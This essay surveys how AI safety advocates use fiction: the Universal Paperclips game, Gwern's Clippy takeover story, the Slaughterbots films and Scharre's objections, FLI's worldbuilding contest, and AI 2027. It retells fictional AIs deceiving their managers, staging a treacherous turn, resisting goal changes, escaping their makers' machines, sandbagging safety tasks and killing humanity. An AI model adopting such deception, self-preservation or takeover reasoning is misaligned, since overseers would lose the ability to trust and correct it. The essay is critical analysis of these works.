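# How AI safety advocates have used fiction and scenarios to communicate risk

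## The paperclip thought experiment as a game and a short story

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Most of what people in the field warn about has never happened. They can't point to a past case of an AI taking power from people the way a campaigner against smoking can point to hospital records. So several advocates have used films, games, short stories and scenarios with specific dates alongside papers and petitions. A story lets an audience follow how one event leads to the next, which an abstract argument rarely does, but a vivid story can also make an unlikely event feel likely.

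Nearly all of these works share a few ideas. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, so progress speeds up sharply. Writers on the subject call a very fast explosion a hard takeoff. The central fear is that a misaligned AI will become superintelligent before anyone can correct it.

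The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in a 2003 paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, because well-meaning programmers had made a mistake in designing its goals. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips. It might kill or manipulate anyone who got in the way, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, all without ill will toward people. Paperclips stand in for any goal that leaves out what people care about. Intelligence would not prevent this outcome, because Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at reaching goals, and that skill can serve any goal.

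### Universal Paperclips

On October 9, 2017, the game designer Frank Lantz released a free browser game in which the player is the paperclip maximizer. It is a clicker, or incremental, game, in which the player presses a button to make a number go up and spends the proceeds on upgrades that make it go up faster. The game was an unlikely hit. Two million people had played it, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, an essay on how Lantz made the game and how it works. A full run takes about six hours, according to *Universal Paperclips Turns AI Doom Into a Meditation* (Warren, 2026).

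*Universal Paperclips* begins much like a game about running a lemonade stand. The opening screen shows little more than a counter at zero, a button marked "Make Paperclip" and 1,000 inches of wire. Each click turns some of the wire into a clip. The player sets the price, initially 25 cents, and tries to sell clips quickly without charging too little. Sales pay for more wire, marketing, and "AutoClippers", which cost $5 at first and make clips automatically.

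Then the AI's human managers begin to trust it. The player starts with two units of trust and earns a third at 1,000 clips, and each new unit allows one more processor or block of memory. These generate "operations", which buy research projects. The early projects are harmless, such as one that makes the AutoClippers 25% faster for 750 operations. A later one, Hypno Harmonics, uses "neuro-resonant frequencies" to influence what consumers buy. Others benefit humanity and earn trust. Curing male pattern baldness brings 20 units and world peace only 12, as a joke about people. An AI that cares only about paperclips has good reason to do its managers favors as long as they control the processors. The managers can't learn its goal by watching it, because an AI that did care about people would behave the same way.

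The favors end with the HypnoDrones, officially "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". As Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* notes, they bring the world under the AI's complete control by an advertising method that Lantz never reveals. There is no battle, and nobody dies on screen. Prices are now in paperclips because there is nobody left to pay in dollars. In the game's code, part of which 50 Years of Text Games reprints, a variable called humanFlag marks the change. Once it is zero, a new processor requires a "swarm gift" from the AI's own drones instead of human trust.

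With people out of the way, the player builds harvester drones to collect matter, wire drones to turn it into wire, factories to turn the wire into clips, and solar farms to power everything. In a session that 50 Years of Text Games reproduces, the screen shows 5.9 octillion grams of "Available Matter", which is about the mass of the Earth and includes any surviving humans. The factories in this session make 1.3 quadrillion clips a second.

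When the planet's resources run out, the player launches von Neumann probes, machines that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. The player divides a limited number of points, which Lantz again calls trust, among traits such as a probe's speed, rate of replication and resistance to hazards. More trust makes for better probes, but some of their descendants undergo "value drift", meaning they stop caring about paperclips and turn on the other probes. The player, having escaped its own makers' control, now struggles to control the machines it has made. In one late session the player had launched 2,385 probes, which had 77.6 octillion descendants, of which 5.9 octillion had drifted.

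In Universal Paperclips, the screen shows for hours that the player's probes have explored 0.000000000000% of the universe, and then the figure starts to climb. A writer for Vice was following a friend's game by text message when this happened, and the friend, unexpectedly choked up, asked the writer to hold his hand. The universe contains enough matter for thirty septendecillion clips (a three followed by 55 zeroes). When that matter is gone, the player can still take apart the machines that did the work. One of the last projects, described in the Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Disassemble the Swarm*, dismantles every drone for the trace amounts of clips in it.

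Few players would defend any of this, yet they do it willingly. This seems to be because only one number counts as progress, so players choose how to raise it but never whether to, and because the interface shows only what a paperclip maximizer would need to know. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* watched public demand for paperclips reach 886% and could only guess what that meant for society, which might have been collapsing. Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, calls the effect "thinking like the computer". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about misaligned AI for decades, praised the game in Wired for conveying what it is like to be something very far from human.

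Lantz took up the idea as a game designer, not as a campaigner for AI safety. He directed the Game Center at New York University at the time, and had earlier founded a studio that the social-games company Zynga bought. According to *50 Years of Text Games*, he thought making a clicker game would be a good way to learn the programming language JavaScript, and he liked that other designers considered the genre garbage. In Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018), a podcast interview, he said that he sat down to design a clicker game first and thought of the theme afterwards. In GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, however, he said that he had been following the debate about AI safety with a lot of interest, and that a clicker game gives people first-hand experience of ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal. He also hoped to give players a feel for exponential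 growth, which human brains don't grasp easily.

Lantz wanted players to experience a "double movement". He told Y Combinator that they should become "completely beholden to the project of making this number go up", but also step back and wonder what else in their lives is like that. He pointed out that players are intelligent, and that their intelligence doesn't make the goal less absurd. Bostrom makes the same point about superintelligence, and in the game the player's own behavior is evidence for it. Asked whether the average player takes away such lessons, Lantz was less sure: "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening." The number of players doesn't show whether they do, and it would take experiments to find out whether games or stories change attitudes.

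Some players interpreted the game differently. One critic quoted in *50 Years of Text Games* saw a parallel with capitalism, as a distributed intelligence that nobody controls and that uses the planet for profit. The Rhizome reviewer disputes the premise that the player is the AI, and after a few hours felt more like an amateur researcher who had lent processing power to a confined AI.

Lantz's game proves little about real AI. He wrote rules under which the AI can always win, and he skipped the hardest step by never explaining how the HypnoDrones work. A later game, *RSI Simulator* (2026), is more explicit about such limits. Dan Robinson made it with Justin Wang at the investment firm Paradigm. The player runs an AI lab and tries to reach self-sustaining acceleration. The game uses real economic models of AI research, but its makers say they chose the numbers for teaching, not predictive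 accuracy.

Opinions differ on how well the thought experiment has aged. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* retells it with a modest goal of one million clips. The AI makes them but can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it converts the solar system into equipment for checking. The article then concedes that "significant cracks" have appeared in the concepts behind such scenarios, because today's most advanced systems seem much more human than Bostrom or Yudkowsky could have anticipated. But Warren replayed the game in September 2026 and found that the joke now "lands harder".

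### An AI that reads about Clippy

Modern systems seem human partly because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including stories about evil AIs. Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (March 2022) uses this fact in its plot. The AI reads a review of what can only be Lantz's game, and the review helps lead it to try to take over the world. Gwern, who writes under a pseudonym, publishes long, heavily referenced essays on machine learning and other subjects. The title plays on Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office. Readers of AI safety forums had long used the name for the paperclip maximizer.

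Gwern's stated aim was to imagine a hard takeoff "using solely known sorts of NN & scaling effects". NN stands for neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, and scaling effects are the gains in ability that come from larger networks, more data and more computing power. Skeptics often object that a sudden takeoff would need some unknown breakthrough, whereas Gwern tried to write one that needs only a bit of luck.

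The headings give the elapsed time, from "1 Second" to "1 Century", though the last few have no narrative under them. In the first second, a researcher at a fictional company, MoogleBook, starts a training run because a reviewer of his paper wants error bars. The run is small enough to stay under an international reporting threshold. The system, HQU, practices on a huge range of tasks, including programming and using websites, and learns that taking control of the environment is generally a good way to solve a problem. At three in the morning, with nobody watching the logs, its abilities jump, and it now has a model of the world that includes itself.

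Next HQU comes across an old web page about an AI named Clippy that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, a pattern that AI safety writers call a treacherous turn. Censors had screened the training data for sensitive terms, but "paperclip" was not on their list. HQU is built to predict text, and to predict Clippy's next words it has to model what Clippy would think. Because the description of Clippy's training matches its own, HQU considers whether it might be Clippy and puts the chance at about one in 100,000.

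HQU imagines how Clippy's story would end, with Clippy in control of the computers that hand out its reward and nobody left to interfere, and estimates that the reward would be astronomically large. It multiplies the size of that reward by the chance of getting it. Even a one in 100,000 chance makes the gamble worthwhile if the prize is more than 100,000 times larger than the ordinary reward, so HQU's choices begin to shift toward what Clippy would do. HQU then treats these choices as evidence that it is Clippy, since an AI that acts like Clippy is more likely to be Clippy. Its estimate of that probability climbs to 0.1% and keeps rising. The reasoning is circular because HQU produces the evidence it learns from, but nothing in its training penalizes that.

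The AI, which Gwern by now calls Clippy, quickly escapes the company's machines, gathers money and computing power, turns people against one another and trains a far more capable successor. A cautious government lab has its own AI, which detects the danger, but the lab's safeguards slow it down, and when the alarm finally comes, the managers decide to double-check it. By the section titled "1 Month", nobody is left to oppose Clippy. Hardly anyone in the story does anything unusually stupid. During the takeover, the researcher who started it all goes to a bar, oversleeps and argues with strangers on Twitter.

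HQU, the AI in Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, seeks reward rather than paperclips, and takes its plan from fiction. This makes the story less vulnerable than Bostrom's original to the complaint that nobody would build a machine with such a silly goal. But readers soon raised a different question in the story's thread on LessWrong, a forum where people discussed AI risk long before it was a mainstream subject. If HQU can conclude from a story that it is Clippy, why couldn't it conclude from a friendlier story that it is a well-behaved AI? One reader suggested flooding the internet with plausible stories of that kind. Another answered that the Clippy story appeals to HQU because it shows a way to get more reward, which friendlier stories don't. That answer works only if the AI really does maximize reward, and another commenter doubted that training produces such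 an AI. In their view, training reinforces whatever actions earned reward in the past, which doesn't necessarily produce a system that seeks reward in new situations.

### Fiction first, citations afterwards

Almost every piece of jargon in the story links to a research paper or some other reference, but the links stay hidden until the reader reaches the end. They then appear all at once, and the reader can go back and look up terms that seemed invented. Gwern worked out the design in the LessWrong thread. Readers were supposed to dismiss the technical language as technobabble the first time, then keep discovering on a second reading that it referred to something real. An early idea was to print the story twice, once without links and once with them. Ben Pace, another participant, guessed that skimmers would outnumber people who read both versions by about ten to one. The final version only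 requires scrolling, and at least one reader later reported using it exactly as Gwern intended. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, also backed its plot with research, though more openly.

The links impressed many readers, one of whom described "mild existential terror" at the number of them. They also drew criticism. A commenter who knew most of the cited research had read the opening sections several times and still could not work out what sort of system HQU was. The story mentions both evolutionary search, which tries random changes and keeps the best, and gradient descent, the more efficient method behind nearly all current AI. The commenter asked which of the references were "doing work" in the plot, and whether anything from "1 Day" onward required this exotic hybrid. If an ordinary large model would have served the plot just as well, much of the technical detail is unnecessary.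 Otherwise, Gwern is making an unstated claim about what current methods can't do.

This seems to be the strongest objection in the thread, and Gwern's account of the page design only partly answers it. The links show that the separate elements of the story exist, but they can't show that those elements would combine as they do in the story. A reader who has just found out that the jargon is real may not notice the difference.

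A blunter commenter called the links a Gish gallop, a debater's trick of making more claims than an opponent has time to refute. Others objected that a Gish gallop consists of unrelated arguments, whereas Gwern presents one argument with support for each step. Elsewhere in the thread, a reader objected more specifically that many of the links do not support the claims attached to them, such as the one to MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Gwern cites MuZero for learning to search through possible moves implicitly, inside its neural network, but its designers had programmed the search explicitly. Another participant replied that the network learns to predict the results of that search, so it may well learn something similar. They did not agree, but by then they were discussing how a real system works.

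Gwern replied at length to some other technical critics. A cryptography researcher complained that the AI raises money through a flaw in a kind of cryptocurrency software that no competent team would build. Gwern answered that the implausibility was deliberate, since real cryptocurrency projects have lost fortunes through worse decisions. The same critic called it absurd that HQU could run across scattered computers at anything close to its original speed. This objection is more damaging because the rest of the plot depends on HQU being able to do so. Several people doubted the ending because, although software can spread in minutes, factories take years to build, and an AI that killed everyone would still need electricity and spare parts. Gwern responded that computers need far less power than a civilization, and that the AI would have plenty of time once humanity was gone. One skeptic accepted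 that the AI could kill everyone but expected it to spend years rebuilding an economy from rubble, with a real chance of breaking down along the way.

Gwern seems to have expected a more philosophical complaint, about whether an AI can really think. Near the end of the story, the narrator assures readers that the AI doesn't really think or plan and only "fake-thinks", then adds in brackets that the deaths are real. When a reader asked whether this was sincere, Gwern explained that it was mockery, and that a lack of consciousness has no bearing on safety unless it leaves the AI unable to do something that matters.

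Such arguments are possible because the story lays out a chain of causes, any of which could be wrong. The whole story is also less likely than any one of its steps. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is only about 35%. A defender in the thread replied that the story was never meant as a likely future, but was meant to show how the usual reasons for thinking AI will stay safe can fail. On that reading, a mistaken step is less serious because other routes may lead to the same outcome, but someone still has to describe them. Lantz's game gives critics much less to check. It lets players experience how completely a pointless goal can take over an intelligent mind, but doesn't show how a real AI would acquire such a goal or get past the people who wanted to stop it.

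## The Slaughterbots film and the contest for hopeful futures

Lantz released his paperclip game in October 2017 without asking players to do anything about AI. *Slaughterbots*, a short film released a month later, calls for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, funded the film, which relies on fear. In 2022 FLI instead offered prizes for stories about a future with advanced AI that people might look forward to.

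### The film and its reception

The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had been arguing for a ban at the United Nations since 2015. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, he complains that the media kept illustrating the subject with robots from the *Terminator* films. The pictures made people think that the weapons were science fiction, or that the danger was Skynet, the software in those films that becomes conscious and turns on humanity. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a very senior Defense Department official had made the same mistake, assuring him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet.

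Russell worried about the number of weapons, because if nobody has to steer each one, an attacker can launch as many as they can buy. He estimated that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. He calls this a weapon of mass destruction, and in one respect worse than a nuclear bomb, because the attacker could choose the victims, such as all the males between 12 and 60 in a city or everyone in an ethnic group.

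Russell wrote a one-page outline, but little of it survived. The production company came up with the opening, in which the chief executive of a fictional arms maker, StratoEnergetics, presents a tiny drone to a live audience. The drone has face recognition and dodges attempts to catch it. It flies at a mannequin and blasts open its skull. He promises that hardly any countermeasure can stop it. The rest of the film, which lasts just under eight minutes in all, cuts between this sales pitch and a series of massacres for which nobody claims responsibility. Drones kill members of the US Congress from one party, then university students in several countries. At the end Russell appears as himself and says that AI could do humanity enormous good, even in defense, but that the technology in the film already exists and time to act is running out.

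Russell presented the film in Geneva on November 13, 2017, at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held during UN weapons talks (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). Many of his AI colleagues thought the sales pitch in the film was real, although even the drone in the executive's hand is computer-generated. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners, who wanted a ban, had given a similar estimate of 20 to 30 years, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most.

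The film had over 2 million views within about six weeks and, according to the Future of Life Institute's press release *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), over 70 million by late 2021. Russell noticed that stills from it gradually began to replace Terminators in news articles about autonomous weapons. He called this a "pleasing side effect", since he had made the film to show people the danger.

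### Scharre's four objections

The best-known critic of the film was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Scharre is a former Army Ranger who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In December 2017 he wrote about the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He begins the extract in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) by granting that the film "works great" as propaganda. But he thought it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban, and that its slick production helps to hide the gaps in its logic.

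Scharre disputed four of the film's assumptions: that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defense exists, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes all four in full. He rated the four assumptions between questionable and "completely fanciful", but did not dispute that somebody could build the drone. Russell and FLI's Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered him point by point in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018. Russell also made most of the same points in interviews with Crowder, shortly before Scharre's article, and with the news site Breaking Defense, some time after it.

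Russell guessed that a wartime crash program could mass-produce the weapon in under two years without research breakthroughs. He told Breaking Defense that a Swiss government department had already made some and found that they worked, so the only remaining obstacle was manufacturing them at scale. A Lawfare article likewise estimated that such weapons would not be difficult to mass-produce, with an onboard computer about the size of a sugar cube.

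The war in Ukraine has since resolved about half of this question. Choussat (2026) reports that drone strikes now cause the majority of both Russian and Ukrainian casualties, and that small drones are the deadliest kind. Causing that many casualties requires building lethal small drones in enormous numbers. But armies build them to fight other armies, and people still fly most of them by radio or fiber-optic cable, with AI taking over only for the last stretch of the flight.

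This is awkward for Russell as well as for Scharre. Russell had told Crowder that an attacker with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, but that anyone who wanted tens of thousands would have to make them autonomous. Both armies have used far more than that with pilots, though over years rather than in the single attack he feared most. Choussat says armies still rely on pilots because software struggles to tell enemies from friends on a battlefield full of decoys and camouflage. That is less reassuring for civilians than it sounds, because finding one known face on a campus is easier for a drone than finding a hidden tank.

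Scharre was most scornful about the lack of any defense in the film. He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or net small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" would stop the ones in the film. Crowder had put a similar point to Russell, who laughed off the executive's boast ("of course, he would say that") but largely agreed with it. Russell said that the one laser he knew of could shoot down a single, fairly large drone at a time, that builders could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses, and that defensive swarms would have to be waiting almost everywhere an attack might come. Scharre told Breaking Defense that bullets also work pretty well, and that in Iraq in 2005 a friend of his had shot down a drone that turned out to be American.

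Scharre is right that countermeasures exist, and Choussat lists counterdrone defenses among the things an autonomous drone would have to anticipate. Yet two armies with strong reasons to stop small drones still lose more people to them than to anything else. Scharre expected investment in defenses to grow with the threat. It probably has, but so has investment in getting past them. Some drones, for example, are controlled through a fiber-optic cable, so they have no radio signal to jam. Chicken wire would do little to protect people walking outdoors.

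The disagreement about terrorists matters most for the proposed treaty. Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons from leaking, but that nothing could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology is already everywhere. If so, a ban would not stop the attacks for which it is most needed. Russell responded by pointing to the treaty on chemical weapons. Anyone can find recipes for those weapons online, and Syria has used them, but nobody mass-produces them, and manufacturers have to check who is ordering large amounts of the ingredients. Russell accepted that no treaty would stop people from making a few drones in a garage. He wanted to prevent legal mass production, which he thought would make swarms as easy to get as assault rifles.

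Nobody has tested that argument, because no ban exists, but it does explain why the film shows massacres rather than single assassinations. People can already attempt assassinations with ordinary drones, and somebody tried to kill the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro with two of them.

*Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) describes two new examples of large coordinated attacks. One non-state group had launched 13 homemade drones at a Russian air base in Syria, and another had sent three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi oil tanker. Scharre predicted more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, and eventually true swarms, but not on a scale that would justify the words "weapons of mass destruction". So far the evidence favors him on this point. In November 2026, activists who want a ban said that drones able to strike independently had been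 used in select instances in conflict zones but not widely, which is far short of the killings in the film.

Scharre ended by playing down the dispute. He wrote that people who agree on what is technologically feasible can still disagree about how it will play out, and that this has as much to do with politics and human institutions as with engineering (CNAS, 2018). Commenters had similar trouble with Gwern's story, whose parts were real but might not fit together. A film can show a working drone, but whether governments would stockpile it, lose control of it or agree to ban it is a guess about how people will behave. *Slaughterbots* presents both with equal vividness.

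### The sequel and the treaty talks

FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on November 30, 2021, shortly before another UN conference. In it, many kinds of groups use the weapons, but unlike the first film, it also presents a solution, based on the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for a treaty. In its publicity, FLI said that some people had thought the first film technically unfeasible, but that slaughterbots had since appeared on the battlefield.

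The main evidence was the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. A 2021 UN report described how such drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell takes this to mean that the drones acted autonomously, though the quoted words leave some doubt about how autonomous they were. The Kargu-2, which is the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive, is also much bigger than the weapon in the film. This evidence works better as a reply to the Russian ambassador than to Scharre, who had accepted from the start that the technology was real.

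Diplomats have moved slowly. The 2017 meeting produced an agreement to keep talking, and the 2021 round failed. By then about 30 countries supported a treaty, while the United States and Russia opposed any binding agreement. In 2019, a group of advocates and opponents met at Tegmark's house and discussed a compromise that would ban only autonomous weapons below a certain size. It would have covered the drone in *Slaughterbots* but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell thought this was better than nothing, but feared it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill.

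The latest review conference closed in Geneva on November 21, 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of the year, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting them. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), countries at the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Decisions under this convention need consensus, so any one country can block them, and activists blamed Russia and the United States. Tegmark complained that governments had settled for talking about the subject for the 14th year. In 2017 Russell had put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even, an estimate that now looks about right or slightly optimistic.

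None of this shows that the film changed any government's policy. Most countries now support work toward a treaty, but the talks began three years before *Slaughterbots*, and many other groups have campaigned for one. The Dutch government endorsed a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons in 2022 on the recommendation of an advisory committee. The film, which drew 70 million views, may have helped keep the subject in the news, but the countries that can block a treaty still had military reasons to do so.

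### Prizes for a good 2045

On January 1, 2022, a month after the *Slaughterbots* sequel came out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a contest for hopeful visions of the future. FLI wrote on its *Worldbuilding competition* page that media depictions of the future are "overwhelmingly dystopian". It had contributed to this itself with *Slaughterbots*, which CNN had called the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017.

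The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, comes close to explaining the change of approach. FLI warns that if campaigners describe a risk too vividly, people may react to the possibility of disaster, however unlikely, and turn against the whole technology. That reaction is useful in a campaign to ban a weapon, but FLI did not want it for AI in general, which it hopes will benefit everyone. Yet FLI found positive messages hard to write because so few people had worked out what a good future with advanced AI would contain.

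So FLI asked the public to try worldbuilding, which means inventing a detailed, consistent fictional world, as novelists and screenwriters do. Under FLI's rules, the year is 2045, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, has existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world is not dystopian.

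Entrants had to supply a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for every year, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, and a piece of art, music or video. They also had to answer a long list of questions, including how the world had kept AGI safe and controlled, how it had avoided an arms race, and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% live in the imagined world. The questions were well chosen, because explaining who holds power in Beijing in 2045 and how they got there is much harder than writing a pleasant scene set in that year. FLI offered up to $100,000 in prizes, with $20,000 for the winner. It received entries from 144 teams, with 352 members in 44 countries, and chose 20 finalists.

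Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where FLI posted the announcement, liked the idea much better than the rules. Several expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a couple of years and upset every balance of power, so they doubted that a plausible story could follow the rules. An organizer replied that they had wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting", and cited a forecasting site that gave about a 20% chance of a gap longer than five years between AGI and superintelligence. That is a fair defense of the rule about timing, but entrants also had to assume lasting peace and a stable balance of power.

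Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, made a more careful objection. He accepted the requirement that the future be good, but worried that writers would meet it by assuming good luck, such as slow AI progress or AI safety turning out to be easy, and that FLI would then base real plans on their stories. He asked readers to imagine a similar contest in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. The writers would have made the virus less infectious and masks more effective, and a government that relied on their stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too weak to stop the virus. He advised writers to start from a realistic world and let people's actions improve it, however difficult those actions might be. An organizer agreed that good outcomes due to effort are more useful to read about than those due to luck, and said that FLI would consider adjusting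 the rules.

A blunter critic called the exercise propaganda and thought that choosing real projects based on fiction was harmful. A defender compared it to the business plan of a rocket company that hopes to settle Mars, which is also an unlikely and overly specific story but gives people something to work toward.

One of the finalists later returned to the discussion and admitted to some of what Kokotajlo had feared. In this entrant's world, prediction markets (in which people bet on future events) and other new institutions help humanity make wiser decisions and so manage the arrival of AI safely. The entrant confessed to "playing on easy mode" by making the adoption of these institutions look effortless and inevitable, when it would actually be a long shot and take a lot of work. The entrant's excuse was that the story might inspire people to do that work.

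The same finalist was surprised that, despite the rules, so many of the other entries were gloomy and full of giant corporations and climate disaster. Few dealt with whether people could control AI at all, and many contestants didn't seem to realize that this was a hard problem. If that description is fair, many of the gloomy entries were still optimistic about the danger FLI cares about most, mostly because contestants had overlooked it.

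FLI announced the winners in mid-2022, and Jones (2022) congratulated an entrant called Mako in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*. A podcast series about the winning worlds followed. FLI also took part in a panel for Hollywood writers called "From Slaughterbots to Utopias", and partnered in a second contest, for the pilot script of a television series set in a future that most people would like to live in.

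The contest reached far fewer people than the film. FLI's figures for the contest cover its 352 entrants, not its readers, while the film had 70 million views. Each entrant did spend much longer on the contest than the eight minutes it takes to watch the film, and a small group may be enough to provide the new collaborators and policy ideas that FLI was partly looking for. But FLI also hoped to change how the wider public imagines the future, which would have required an audience closer in size to that of *Slaughterbots*.

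## AI 2027 and the charge that it is science fiction

Kokotajlo had advised the writers in FLI's contest to start from a realistic world. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published their own attempt, *AI 2027*, for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. *AI 2027* describes month by month how an American company might build a superintelligence within about two and a half years, and what might follow (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It is a scenario forecast, a story of one possible future based on estimates and meant to be checked against events. It therefore gives dates, whereas Gwern never said when the takeover would happen.

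### How the authors built it

The authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. In the first ending they finished, nearly everybody dies. They later added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which people act out how governments and companies might respond to events. More than 100 people commented, including dozens of AI policy experts and dozens of technical experts. In separate supplements, the authors estimate the growth of computing power, the date of the first superhuman programmer and the speed of progress after that, among other things.

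The popular blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite all this as a story, and his co-authors jokingly credit him with the fun parts. Kokotajlo also had a forecasting record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had written a rougher scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he foresaw American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

### The plot

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is a few months ahead of its rivals and uses its AIs mainly to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues express the speedup as a multiplier. At 1.5, the company improves its methods as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. It reaches that level in early 2026 with Agent-1. In January 2027, Agent-2, which is trained continuously, raises the multiplier to 3. China steals it within weeks. In March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which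 is a better programmer than any human. With 200,000 copies running, the multiplier rises only to 4, because research also takes good judgment and computing power for experiments. By September, Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year of progress every week.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain tried to train it to be honest, but could reliably reward honesty only when someone could check the answer, so Agent-4 learned to look honest and to care about succeeding at its tasks. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. The older Agent-3 then finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety tasks when random noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been using some of its brainpower to do the work badly. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' warning to the New York Times. A committee of executives and officials must decide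 whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials in Washington. American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to build up their arms, then arrange a peace deal under which a jointly designed AI replaces both countries' AIs. The new AI serves neither country. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

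In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. Researchers isolate the copies of Agent-4 from one another, question them separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They return to a weaker model that reasons in plain English, which people can read, and build up from it to a superintelligence that follows orders. Poverty disappears, but a very small group of people controls the AIs. The authors stress in an appendix that they don't recommend this path.

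### Marcus's case

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions, and Rodriguez and Cox later put its readership in the millions. Vice President JD Vance, whom Axios' *First look* (2026) counts among those readers, said in an interview that he was worried about AI and had read the paper.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's promises, wished that people took AI 2027 less seriously. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science", much as Scharre had praised *Slaughterbots* as propaganda but dismissed its argument. Marcus shares the goal of getting people to act, but thinks such stories speed up the race they warn about.

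Marcus's main complaint is that *AI 2027* never explains how anyone builds the agents, which is only partly fair. He says that Agent-2 "just happens, by magic", but the passage he quotes, about datacenters full of Agent-2 copies producing training data, describes a time when Agent-2 already exists. A few pages earlier, *AI 2027* says that OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on filtered artificial data, on recordings of people solving long tasks, for which the company pays billions of dollars, and on a growing range of games, coding problems and research tasks. For Agent-3 it names two techniques. One lets the AI pass richer information than words from one step of its reasoning to the next, and the other trains it to reach quickly the answers that it first found with great effort. Marcus compares these to the technobabble in *Star Trek*. They are real research ideas, but naming them doesn't show that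 they will work by March 2027. By Agent-4 his complaint is correct, because *AI 2027* says only that Agent-3 made "substantial algorithmic strides". From then on it relies on the general claim that enough fast and capable researchers will find something.

Marcus, who had a novelist's help in spotting the literary devices, also describes how the story distracts readers from such gaps. Just when a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the scene moves to the White House, where the president has seen it in a briefing and agrees with his advisers that human-level AI is near. The language starts out neutral and becomes more emotional, and the AIs become more like people. These techniques make the story more persuasive than its evidence, but they don't make the forecast wrong.

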